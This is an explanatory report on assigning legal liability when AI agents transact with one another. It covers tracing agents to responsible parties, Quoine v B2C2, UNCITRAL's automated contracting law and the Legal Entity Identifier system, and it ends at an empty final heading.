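# Assigning legal responsibility when autonomous agents transact with other agents

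## What it takes to trace an agent's transaction to someone responsible

An AI agent is software that takes actions without a human approving each step. Companies and consumers use agents to shop, negotiate and pay, and the other side of the deal may use one too. Only people and legal entities can be parties in law, so software cannot be one. Legal entities are companies and other bodies that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Assigning responsibility for an agent's transaction therefore means connecting what the software did to a person or legal entity that is legally responsible for it, on both sides of the deal. The final legal step is attribution, which means treating a program's act as the act of a particular person or entity.

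In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer needs 4,000 valves, but its buying agent orders 40,000 from a distributor's selling agent at an agreed price of €12 each. The bill is €480,000, including €432,000 for valves nobody at the manufacturer wanted. No employee at either company looked at the order before it went through.

### Who might answer for the valves

Each of the two companies is a principal, the person or legal entity for whom an agent acts. Each may also be the deployer, which puts the agent into operation, although the manufacturer could instead have hired a purchasing service that runs agents for many clients. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority drew up with more than 20 members of the country's legal community, divides the deployers' suppliers into developers of the underlying language model,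 makers of the tools an agent calls, platforms for building agents and firms that sell finished ones. It also lists what each controls and what each might do wrong.

The extra zero could have come from many places on that list. A stock database may have returned the wrong figure, or the model may have misread the right one. The firm that sold the agent may have left out a check on order size, and the manufacturer may have set no spending limit. The distributor has a similar set of suppliers, and its selling agent may have proposed the larger quantity. If the agents met on an online marketplace, the marketplace was also involved, as were the payment providers that moved the money.

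In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) lists much the same parties for a family holiday that an agent books badly, and notes that no rule picks one of them. General law gives some guidance. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed harm from AI. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Burges Salmon, a law firm that took part in the work, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is generally not likely to be liable if the use was unforeseeable. Between companies in the same supply chain, the taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the liability.

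A contract can also make it unnecessary to find out who caused an error. The IMDA group considers a company whose agents buy all week but whose staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could write into its contracts a right to cancel any purchase within the week. With that clause, the manufacturer could return the 36,000 valves without anyone having to find out where the zero came from. The distributor would have to agree to the clause and would probably charge for the risk. Without it, the manufacturer faces what many in the group saw as a serious problem of proof, because the evidence is in the logs and private code of several companies. Some members doubted that a claimant could ever pinpoint what had gone wrong inside a system that learned its behaviour from data.

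### Why the software cannot answer for itself

A suit against the buying agent would fail because only a legal person, either a human being or a body such as a company, can owe the distributor a duty or a debt. According to an article in Solicitors Journal, AI agents cannot own property, enter contracts in their own right or bear liability. An agent may control a digital wallet and move the money in it, but under US law it carries no legal responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026).

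The distributor also cannot rely on vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs, because that rule applies only when the wrongdoer is a legal person. The UK taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for the failures of an AI system itself, though an employer is still liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using one.

To assign responsibility, courts look to whoever designed, deployed or used the program, rather than the program itself. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a 2025 California statute bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability, so the statute doesn't make them automatically liable.

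Legislators could make agents legal persons, as they did with corporations. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers this idea and points out that each agent would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Unless agents become legal persons or each has its own company, someone else has to pay what an agent owes.

### Four questions for each side

Tracing comes before blame. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, argues that a court cannot begin to assess whether a human was negligent until somebody has identified the AI that acted and tied its actions to the human who sent it. For the valve order, a tracing system has to settle four things:

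1. Which agent acted?
2. For which legal entity did it act?
3. With what authority? In other words, what had that entity permitted the agent to do, and within what limits?
4. Can the other side find that entity and make it pay?

Both companies need the answers, because either may have a claim against the other. The distributor will want its €480,000 if the manufacturer refuses delivery. The manufacturer will want €432,000 back if it pays and then discovers that the selling agent changed the quantity.

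The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. This means establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Collecting any money owed is a further step, and a system can do one of these things well without addressing the others.

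*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and Ben Chayim, 2026) describes a way to trace an unknown agent through the vendor that hosts its language model. Many agents run on such hosted models, and the vendor keeps logs for each customer account. An authorised party plants a chosen signal in material that the agent will read, and the vendor searches a narrow time window of its logs for that signal to find the account. The method reliably identified sessions in tests with communication, web and cybersecurity agents, but it would not work for an agent running on a downloaded model, because no vendor would hold the logs. If the distributor's price list had carried such a signal, the model vendor could have named the account behind the valve order. That account might belong to the manufacturer, its purchasing service or a trainee with a company credit card, and the logs would not show how many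 valves the account holder had permission to buy.

Now suppose the buying agent carried a credential (a digitally signed statement that other computers can check) that named the manufacturer. The distributor would know whom to invoice, but still not whether the agent was authorized to order 40,000.

For that, it needs to see a mandate, a signed and machine-readable record of what the principal allowed. The 4,000 valves would have cost €48,000, so a cautious manufacturer might have set a limit of €50,000 per order. If the selling agent's software checks that limit, it can reject an order for €480,000 immediately. If the limit is only in the manufacturer's files, the distributor learns of it once there is a legal dispute. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a similar problem for banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent without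 seeing what the shopper authorised.

A visible mandate does not rule out a mistake by the agent. Wagman writes that a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted the user's wishes correctly. If the manufacturer had set the limit at €500,000, every signature would have been in order and the valves would have been just as useless.

Hadfield and Koh consider registering every agent to an identified person or entity and making that party accountable for everything the agent does, but they see two obstacles. Few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control. The ordinary law of agency, written for human representatives, also binds a principal only to acts within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. Even a perfect record of who sent the agent would not settle whether an order ten times too large falls within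 that authority, which is a question of contract law.

Even with proof that the agent acted for a named subsidiary of the manufacturer, within its mandate, the distributor may be unable to collect. The subsidiary may have only €2,000 in the bank, or it may be in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment. For firms, the law provides at least the first part of a remedy through registration. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and that this is part of what makes strangers willing to sign contracts with it. They found no equivalent registration for agents.

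### What makes agents harder to trace than ordinary software

An ordinary purchasing program buys a known part from a supplier on file when stock falls below a number somebody typed in. If it orders ten times too many, an engineer can find the faulty line and run it again. Very little of this applies to the valve agents.

The manufacturer may be running thirty copies of its buying agent at once. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that anyone can duplicate a model, a software package or an access key, and that no cryptographic mark distinguishes the copies. They cite survey figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. If the manufacturer's agents share a key, an order placed with it could have come from any of the thirty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends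 giving each running instance and sub-agent a lasting identifier of its own, linked to its principal.

The copy that placed the order may also have existed for only a few seconds. By default, many agents keep no memory from one session to the next, so unless somebody kept a log, little is left to examine when the valves arrive. Rerunning the agent proves little because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Its written reasoning, if it survives, is uncertain evidence because, as the IMDA group warns, such explanations may not accurately represent how the agent reached its decision.

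Agents also hand work to other agents. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical job in which the AI model Claude starts 17 instances, consults a future GPT-7 and passes tasks to Qwen, a family of Chinese models. In the valve order, a purchasing agent could ask a sourcing agent to find a supplier, and the sourcing agent could ask a third agent to close the deal. At each hand-off the permissions should stay the same or shrink, so that the €50,000 limit still applies to the agent that places the order. The linked credentials that lead from that agent back to the manufacturer form a delegation chain. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, works well for a single hand-off. They found no production-ready standard that would let every service in a series of hand-offs check the chain back to the human who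 started it.

Finally, the two agents may belong to companies that have never done business with each other. Under Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets agents discover and message one another, an agent's operator publishes a card listing the agent's name, skills and address. No third party vouches for the card's contents. The operator can sign the card, which ties it to a cryptographic key but does not show that the key's holder is a valve distributor or is solvent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

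### Why finance is the nearest precedent, and how far it reaches

Financial markets have faced a version of this problem for years. Trading programs buy from and sell to one another faster than any human can follow, for owners who never meet. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. After such an event, regulators want to know whose orders went into the market, so they have imposed legal duties on firms to ensure that someone can tell them.

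Much of the work of tracing an agent's transaction falls to intermediaries, the brokers, banks and platforms between the two sides that know who their own customers are. *How to Count AIs* compares tracing agents to the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to establish whom they serve. Solicitors Journal also quotes the Hong Kong Monetary Authority telling the boards and senior managers of banks that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions".

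The valve trade differs from finance, where regulators deal with a fairly small population of firms that need a licence, submit to inspection and can lose their business if they fail to identify a customer. A valve distributor typically needs no such licence, and anyone with a laptop and a credit card can set up a buying agent. The manufacturer may not know how many agents it has. Blycha and colleagues believe, without giving a count, that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval. If they are right, some principals will learn that they have an agent only when they are invoiced for its purchase. A direct sale between two companies also has no intermediary with a duty to identify both. A marketplace or bank could take on that job if a law or contract gave it a reason to.

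## Who is bound when two programs make a contract: Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether a company could keep the proceeds of trades that programs had made overnight at about 250 times the market price. The judges knew of no earlier case in which someone had pleaded mistake to escape a contract made by algorithms. Four of the five held that the trades stood. The fifth, Lord Mance, would have allowed them to be undone, and his reasons bear directly on AI agents.

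### A missed password change

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also traded there as a market-maker, keeping offers to buy and sell on display so that customers always had someone to trade with. By its own estimate, it accounted for about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. A Quoine program fetched prices from other exchanges and placed orders based on them. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update this program, so it lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No warning appeared, because warnings were turned off. Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining orders.

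By 19 April so few orders were left that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, as customers who might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The software then automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, an English trading company. Its software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when they were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange did not check whether customers could afford such orders.

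At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible.

Before considering mistake, the court had to decide who had contracted with whom. B2C2 argued that in every trade Quoine was the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. The judges held that B2C2 had contracted directly with the two customers, and that Quoine had only provided the venue. The traders did not know who they were trading with when their orders matched, but the judges did not see this as a problem, because a unique user number made the parties identifiable once a trade was complete. A contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer, even though nobody knew the terms in advance.

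Quoine also relied on a website notice that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the notice was not part of Quoine's contract with users because Quoine had posted it without alerting them.

### Whose knowledge counts, and when

In Singapore, a person who makes a contract while mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, can sometimes escape it. If the other party actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void, as though it had never existed. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

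Nobody at B2C2 or Pulsar knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority looked at B2C2's programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its actions that night followed from what Boonen had written earlier. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to profit from such a mistake.

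The knowledge that counts is what the programmer, or whoever is running the program, knows at any point from the writing of the code until the contract is made. If Boonen had heard about the fault on 18 April and left his software on to exploit it, his knowledge would have counted. His email did not count because he sent it after the trades.

Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had criticised the trial judge's version of this approach. They thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as knowing about a future mistake. But they saw that if nobody's knowledge counted, anyone who traded by program would be immune from the doctrine. The majority answered that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details.

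Quoine lost on both parts of the test. Its customers had believed that they would pay close to the market price, but the majority treated this as an assumption that the exchange would work properly, rather than a mistake about a term. Both programs had behaved exactly as written. The judges then assumed for argument's sake that there had been a relevant mistake and asked what Boonen knew. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know of the customers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". Because the result did not depend on the judges' test of knowledge, a later court might give that test less weight.

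B2C2 won its contract claim, with damages to be determined later, but it did not get the bitcoin itself. The trial judge had refused to order its return because the price had risen so much that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed that there had been no mistake about a term. He would have relied on equity, the part of the law that lets judges set aside a formally valid transaction when enforcing it would be unfair. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have attributed the trades to a fundamental error. B2C2 itself had reached that conclusion the morning after the trades.

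Lord Mance thought the majority's test was nearly impossible to meet, because Quoine had to show either that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or that every conceivable trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. The majority considered Lord Mance's kind of test artificial, because it depended on what people would have thought about a deal they had deliberately left to machines. The traders could have bargained for a right to review the results but had not.

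Lord Mance would also have protected outsiders who bought the bitcoin in good faith. This protection could matter a great deal when programs trade with each other. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although nobody argued that those sales should prevent the reversal.

### An offer that nobody programmed

Suppose a retailer's AI agent is negotiating the sale of 100 laptops worth €900 each and offers them to another company's buying agent at €9 each. The buying agent accepts within a second and pays €900 for €90,000 worth of goods. Boonen had typed in his price of 10 bitcoin, but a language model generated the €9 price during the negotiation, and no one at the retailer could have predicted it.

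The retailer must first show a mistake about a term. There was none in Quoine's case, because the programs had set prices as they were written to, and the majority thought that traders accept whatever their programs do "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". An agent told to clear the stock at good prices has hardly any parameters. The retailer's argument would be much stronger if it had set a minimum of €700, because it could then argue that €9 fell outside what it had agreed to accept.

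The retailer must then show what the buyer knew, but it is hard to say who the programmer is. Engineers at one company trained the language model, another company may have built the buying agent, and an employee of the buyer typed in the instructions. Probably none of them thought about laptops at €9. On the majority's test, the retailer would lose unless one of the people whose knowledge counts had set the agent to hunt for pricing errors, or had noticed this one in time and let the purchase go ahead. An ordinary buyer would therefore keep an accidental windfall. The court does treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but no human would see the price during a one-second purchase.

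The buying agent's log might contain the sentence "this price is probably an error". It is an open question whether that would count as the buyer's knowledge. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own", and the appeal judges limited their rule to deterministic programs.

Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to the laptops. A reasonable buyer would recognise €9 as an error, however the agent had arrived at that price. At €600 the result is less certain, because the same buyer might think the laptops were on clearance.

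### What legislation says

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can enact. In July 2024 it adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it later published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under it, a contract remains valid even if no human reviewed what the programs did.

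Article 7 covers attribution, meaning whose act a program's output is. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this, for example by accepting a trading platform's rules. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests identifying that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other things. An unexpected result is no reason to deny attribution. The €9 offer would therefore be the retailer's, even if another company ran the software.

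The retailer may not have to deliver the laptops even if the offer is attributed to it. Article 8, which countries may leave out, would release the retailer if it could not reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the retailer did not expect it. This is closer to Lord Mance's approach than to the majority's, because the buyer's programmer need not have planned anything. But the article does not explain what a company can be "expected to have known" about a purchase that none of its staff saw. The drafters considered adding guidance on the state of mind behind an automated act but left the matter to judges.

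The parties can also override Article 8 by agreement. B2C2 could have argued that Quoine's irreversibility clause was such an agreement, so the article might not have changed the result in Singapore.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and it is unclear whether any country has enacted this one. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024. The article *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, on the Canadian legal website Slaw, describes a separate template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this model law and UNCITRAL's other recent texts.

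The United States has had legislation on the subject for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every state except New York has enacted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. This clearly covers the laptop sale.

Section 10, on errors, is less useful to the retailer. It lets a human who makes an error while dealing with a program cancel if the program offered no chance to correct it and the human reports it promptly and keeps no benefit, but no human was dealing with a program in the laptop sale. The section also helps a party that followed an agreed procedure for detecting transmission errors when the other party did not, but the €9 offer arrived exactly as the retailer's agent had sent it. Section 10 leaves other errors to the parties' contract and the general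 law of mistake. On mistake, US courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which lets a mistaken party escape the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcement would be unconscionable, unless the mistaken party had taken on the risk. The retailer would probably have a better chance under this rule than under the Singapore majority's test, but it would still have to explain what "reason to know" means for a company whose agent acted alone.

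California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It concerns claims for harm and does not address whether €9 is a binding price. Under the comparable article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law, using an automated system does not in itself excuse a party that breaks the law or its contract.

### The company that deploys the agent and the company that sells it

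British Columbia's small-claims tribunal had rejected a similar excuse in 2024, in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts and concerned incorrect information rather than a contract made by software, but it shows how little a deployer gains by blaming its program.

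The company that supplied the software may be liable as well. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant named Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. They rest on employment statutes that specifically cover an employer's legal agents, and no such statute governs the sale of laptops.

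For purchases, the general law of agency may lead to a similar result. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood consider a company that runs a shopping agent for its customers. The company can be a customer's legal agent, although the software cannot. If a court found that the company was the customer's agent, the company would owe the customer a fiduciary duty, a strict obligation to act in the customer's interests. Much would depend on the terms of service and on how far the customer had set up the software. The customer could then claim against the company, but the seller could usually still hold the customer to the purchase if the company had, or appeared to have, authority to make it.

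European product liability law will do little for the retailer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. However, only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data, excluding property and data used solely for professional purposes. The retailer cannot claim because it is a company and its loss is financial. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but AIhub reports that the proposal has been withdrawn.

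### Does existing law suffice?

*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation that manages the worldwide system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already allocate liability for agents. It says companies mainly lack proof, in a form the parties cannot later deny, of who authorised an agent, what limits applied and what it did. The paper cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who considers the "responsibility gap" still small and believes that contract law can normally settle questions about an agent's authority. Reed qualifies the assessment of the gap with "at least from the perspective of criminal law", so it offers limited support on commercial losses. GLEIF also has an interest in the diagnosis, since its own credentials would supply some of the missing evidence.

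Hadfield and Koh expect that new rules on liability and agency will probably be necessary, because the law is reluctant to hold people responsible for unforeseeable events. They point out that even strict product liability has developed exceptions for such events. They also expect instructions to become more general, such as "go make $1 million", and doubt that users will be able to reliably limit how an agent carries them out. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* raises the same concern and recommends making service providers liable, because they are often best placed to pay compensation.

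The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of claim. When an agent injures a stranger, the stranger usually must prove that somebody was careless, and an unforeseeable act can leave nobody to blame. A contract does not depend on carelessness, and if the retailer is bound by its agent's offer, it is because the offer counts as the retailer's own. This reduces the gap for commercial deals, provided courts treat agents as tools, as UNCITRAL's guide does. If courts instead treated an agent like a human employee with limited authority, a principal could sometimes disown an order its agent had no permission to place, such as one for ten times too many valves.

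The trial judge in Singapore had the programs' design in front of him and heard Boonen explain why he had chosen 10 bitcoin. The five appeal judges worked from much the same facts but disagreed because they applied different tests, so evidence alone would not have resolved the dispute. Better records would certainly help with an AI agent, since there may be nobody who can testify as Boonen did, but a court would still have to decide whether the programmer's knowledge or a reasonable trader's is the one that matters.

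All of these rules depend on knowing who the parties are. Quoine had an account for every trader, Moffatt knew which airline had sold him his ticket, and Mobley knew whose software had screened him. The retailer can argue mistake only if it can find the company that now has its laptops. The UNCITRAL model law attributes an act to whoever used the system but has no procedure for finding that person. Its drafters discussed requiring parties to disclose information such as the identity of whoever deployed a system, but left the matter to other laws.

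## The Legal Entity Identifier: one code for every company

When Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in New York on 15 September 2008, banks around the world needed to know how much the group owed them, and many could not work it out quickly. Lehman consisted of several thousand legal entities in dozens of countries. A bank could have dealt with several of them without dealing with the parent company.

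A bank could have held €40 million of bonds from Lehman's Dutch finance company while a New York subsidiary owed it €25 million on swaps and the London brokerage owed it €15 million for shares. Its exposure to the group would have been €80 million. But if three desks had made the deals, each with its own database, spellings and client numbers, the bank's records would not have shown that the three debtors belonged to the same group. The bank would also have needed to know which company owed which sum, because the Lehman companies went through separate insolvencies. A regulator who wanted the total for a whole country had to repeat the exercise for every bank, and each bank had its own codes.

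The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, led the search for a remedy. According to its *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), the G20 governments backed a single worldwide code, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), in 2011 and endorsed the FSB's plan for it in June 2012.

### How the code works

An LEI is a 20-character code in a format set by the international standard ISO 17442. The first four characters identify the organisation that issued the code, the next 14 identify the entity, and the last two are check digits, which let software detect typing errors. Companies, investment funds and government bodies can all have LEIs. The Voya Ultra Short Income ETF, a US fund, has the code 254900FKI2RDASVD0175.

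To check a code, a program replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z. In the Voya fund's code, F becomes 15, K becomes 20, and the whole code becomes 25490015201822713102831130175. The program then divides this number by 97. A valid code leaves a remainder of 1, as this one does. The issuer chose the check digits to produce that remainder. With 00 in their place, the remainder is 23, and subtracting 23 from 98 gives the check digits, 75.

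Tesseract Academy's *Forty-five days before the LEI becomes the US entity standard* (2026), a consultancy's study of public US records, found that the fund had reported its code to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as 254900FK12RDASVD0175, with the digit 1 in place of the letter I. That version leaves a remainder of 69, so any program that ran the check would have rejected it.

The arithmetic cannot show whether a correctly formed code belongs to the entity that gave it. The same study found three funds that had reported one another's codes to the SEC, and 11 codes that passed the check but were not in the worldwide register.

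Each code leads to a public record. Level 1 data cover who the entity is, including its official name and registered address. Level 2 data cover who owns it, naming a direct parent and an ultimate parent. Both are companies that include the entity in their consolidated accounts, and the ultimate parent is the highest such company.

In the Lehman example, Level 1 would have identified the London brokerage, and Level 2 would have linked it to the holding company in New York. With an LEI next to each debt, the bank could have sorted its three databases by ultimate parent and added up the €80 million in minutes.

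### Who issues the codes and checks the records

The Regulatory Oversight Committee, made up of financial regulators and other public authorities from more than 50 countries, sets policy for the system and supervises GLEIF, the Swiss foundation that the FSB established in 2014. GLEIF accredits the issuers, monitors their work and publishes every record for anyone to use for free. The issuers deal directly with the entities and compete for customers. There were 40 issuers in August 2026, including Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange. An entity that changes issuer keeps its code.

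Only the entity, or someone it has expressly authorised, can apply for its code. This rule is meant to stop an entity from getting several codes, and it seems to work. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) for August counts 6,483 duplicates among 3.4 million records, or about 0.2%.

The issuer compares the application with a reliable source, usually the national business register. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), 87.9% of records were fully confirmed from public sources at the end of June 2026. The rest depend at least partly on information the entity supplied. Some belong to funds or trusts that do not have to file with a local register.

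Holders pay for the system. In the United States, registration costs about $50 to $100, and annual renewal costs about the same, according to a joint rule of nine US agencies in the Federal Register (2026). Renewal is a new check of the record and does not change the code. If the holder does not renew, the code's status changes to "lapsed". If the entity ceases to exist, its code should instead be marked "retired".

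### Companies sign up when a rule makes them

More than 3.1 million LEIs were active on 30 June 2026, compared with about 1.4 million in 2019. By the end of August the number had reached 3,157,150. An LEI counts as active if its record lists the entity as still operating, even if nobody has renewed the code.

Regulation explains most of this growth. In 2019 the FSB counted 101 rules among its members that referred to the LEI. About half required some or all of the firms they covered to have an LEI. The others asked for the code only if a firm already had it, or made it optional. Far fewer firms obtained and renewed codes where no rule required them to.

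The European Union has gone furthest in requiring the LEI. Since January 2018, EU investment firms have not been allowed to make a reportable trade for a client that is eligible for an LEI but has not supplied one, a rule traders call "no LEI, no trade". A large international bank told the FSB that 69% of its European customers had LEIs, compared with 29% of its American customers and 4% of those in Asia and the Pacific. The trading ban is probably not the only reason for the difference, because many other EU rules use the code. A register of such rules compiled by LEI Worldwide (2026), a company that sells LEI registrations, has 122 entries for the EU and 60 for the United States, although some are drafts or only recommend the LEI.

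The Digital Operational Resilience Act, one of the newer EU rules, reaches beyond finance because it requires banks and other financial firms to identify the companies that supply their computer services. A supplier registered in the EU can use either an LEI or a European company number, while one from elsewhere needs an LEI. In *The LEI in Numbers*, Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, credits the act with much of the LEI growth during 2025 in Latvia (35.1%) and Lithuania (26.1%).

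In India, a borrower that owes banks 100 million rupees or more needs an LEI before a bank can renew or increase its credit. GLEIF (2024) describes this requirement as part of a gradual extension to all large corporate borrowers. It affects manufacturers that may never buy a share or a swap. The number of Indian LEIs grew by 49.2% in 2025. In March 2026 the Reserve Bank of India also made the code compulsory for everyone in the financial markets it regulates. By June India had 369,301 active codes, more than any other country.

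The United States has moved more slowly. Warms (2026), in *The LEI in U.S. Law*, reports that federal agencies have used more than 50 incompatible systems for identifying entities. The joint rule by nine of those agencies, in force since 1 October 2026, makes the LEI their common standard but does not require anyone to get one. Each agency must still decide which of its forms will require it.

Tesseract Academy found that all 981,355 records in the SEC's register of filers had a field for an LEI, but only 773 of those fields were filled in. Apple's was empty, even though the company has had an LEI since 2012.

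### Where adoption stalled

There is no worldwide register of companies, so the share covered by the 3.1 million codes can only be estimated. The FSB's best estimate, from 2019, was that 2% to 7% of eligible entities in Canada, the EU and the United States had an LEI, and a far smaller share elsewhere. There are now about 2.2 times as many LEIs worldwide. If coverage had grown as fast in the best-covered place, it would still be only about 15% today, but much of the recent growth has been in India.

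The entities that have codes tend to be large. In Spain, 77% of entities with more than 250 employees had one in 2019, compared with 56% of medium-sized ones. In early data on bank loans in nine EU countries, only 7% of borrowers had LEIs, but those borrowers accounted for 48% of the money lent.

Such coverage is very useful to a regulator tracking financial risk, since the largest debts matter most. Supervisors at the European Central Bank use LEIs, where available, to add up what different banks have lent to the same borrower, a calculation that was so difficult in 2008. The Bank of Russia used them to map Russian holding companies and their foreign subsidiaries, after matching the subsidiaries by name proved unreliable.

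The parent company of every bank that regulators considered globally important in 2018 had an LEI, but many of the banks' subsidiaries did not. If another group like Lehman failed, some of the companies its creditors had dealt with might still have no code.

The FSB gave several reasons for the low coverage elsewhere. Regulators and large banks gain the most from the system, but the companies that register pay for it, and many are small and see little benefit. Most already have a cheap or free number from their national business register, which is all they need to trade at home. A shared code also becomes more useful as more companies have it, and the FSB thought coverage was still too low for voluntary use to spread by itself.

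Price cuts had not overcome this. In 2016 the three largest issuers charged between $160 and $219 for a new code. By 2019 companies in almost every country could get one for $65 or less.

### More than a third of the codes have lapsed

Of the 3,106,013 active codes at the end of June 2026, 1,926,977 were up to date and 1,179,036 (38%) had lapsed. In August, 1,195,418 codes (37.9%) had lapsed. LEI Worldwide's *LEI renewal* (2026) also gives 38% for April, and reports that the number of lapsed codes had risen every month since early 2022, when there were about 720,000.

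GLEIF's official renewal rate for the second quarter was 57.1%, while 62% of all codes were up to date. The second figure is higher because it includes new codes, which do not need renewal for a year. Excluding the about 361,000 codes assigned in the previous 12 months, 57% were up to date, in line with the official rate. Fast growth therefore lowers the lapse rate by adding codes that are too new to have lapsed.

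LEI Worldwide also calculated lapse rates by country and put the United States at 60%. Tesseract Academy counted 202,698 lapsed US codes in August, and dividing that by the 334,629 active US codes at the end of June also gives about 60%. Tesseract Academy's study reports 56.6% because it divides by all US records, including those of entities that no longer exist.

The vendor puts India's lapse rate at 15%. India's renewal rate was 79.3% at the end of 2025, so about 21% of the codes due for renewal had lapsed. After a year of 49.2% growth, only about two-thirds of Indian codes were old enough to be due. Two-thirds of 21% is 14%, close to the vendor's figure. Holders of Indian codes renew more reliably than holders in most countries, but India's lapse rate is also low partly because so many of its codes are new.

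LEI Worldwide attributes India's record to the link with bank credit, which gives a company an immediate reason to keep its code current. Elsewhere, in its experience, codes mostly lapse because the employee who registered them has left or because reminders go to an inbox nobody reads. LEI Worldwide sells renewals and software for managing them, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But the explanation is consistent with the FSB's finding that only 12 member jurisdictions required renewal for any purpose. A company that needed an LEI for a single trade may have no reason to pay to renew it.

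Cost cannot fully explain why companies let their codes lapse. In China, 97.8% of codes have not been renewed, although in 2019 Chinese entities could get and keep one for free. LEI Worldwide thinks most of them came from one large wave of registrations that nobody followed up.

### A quality score of 99.99

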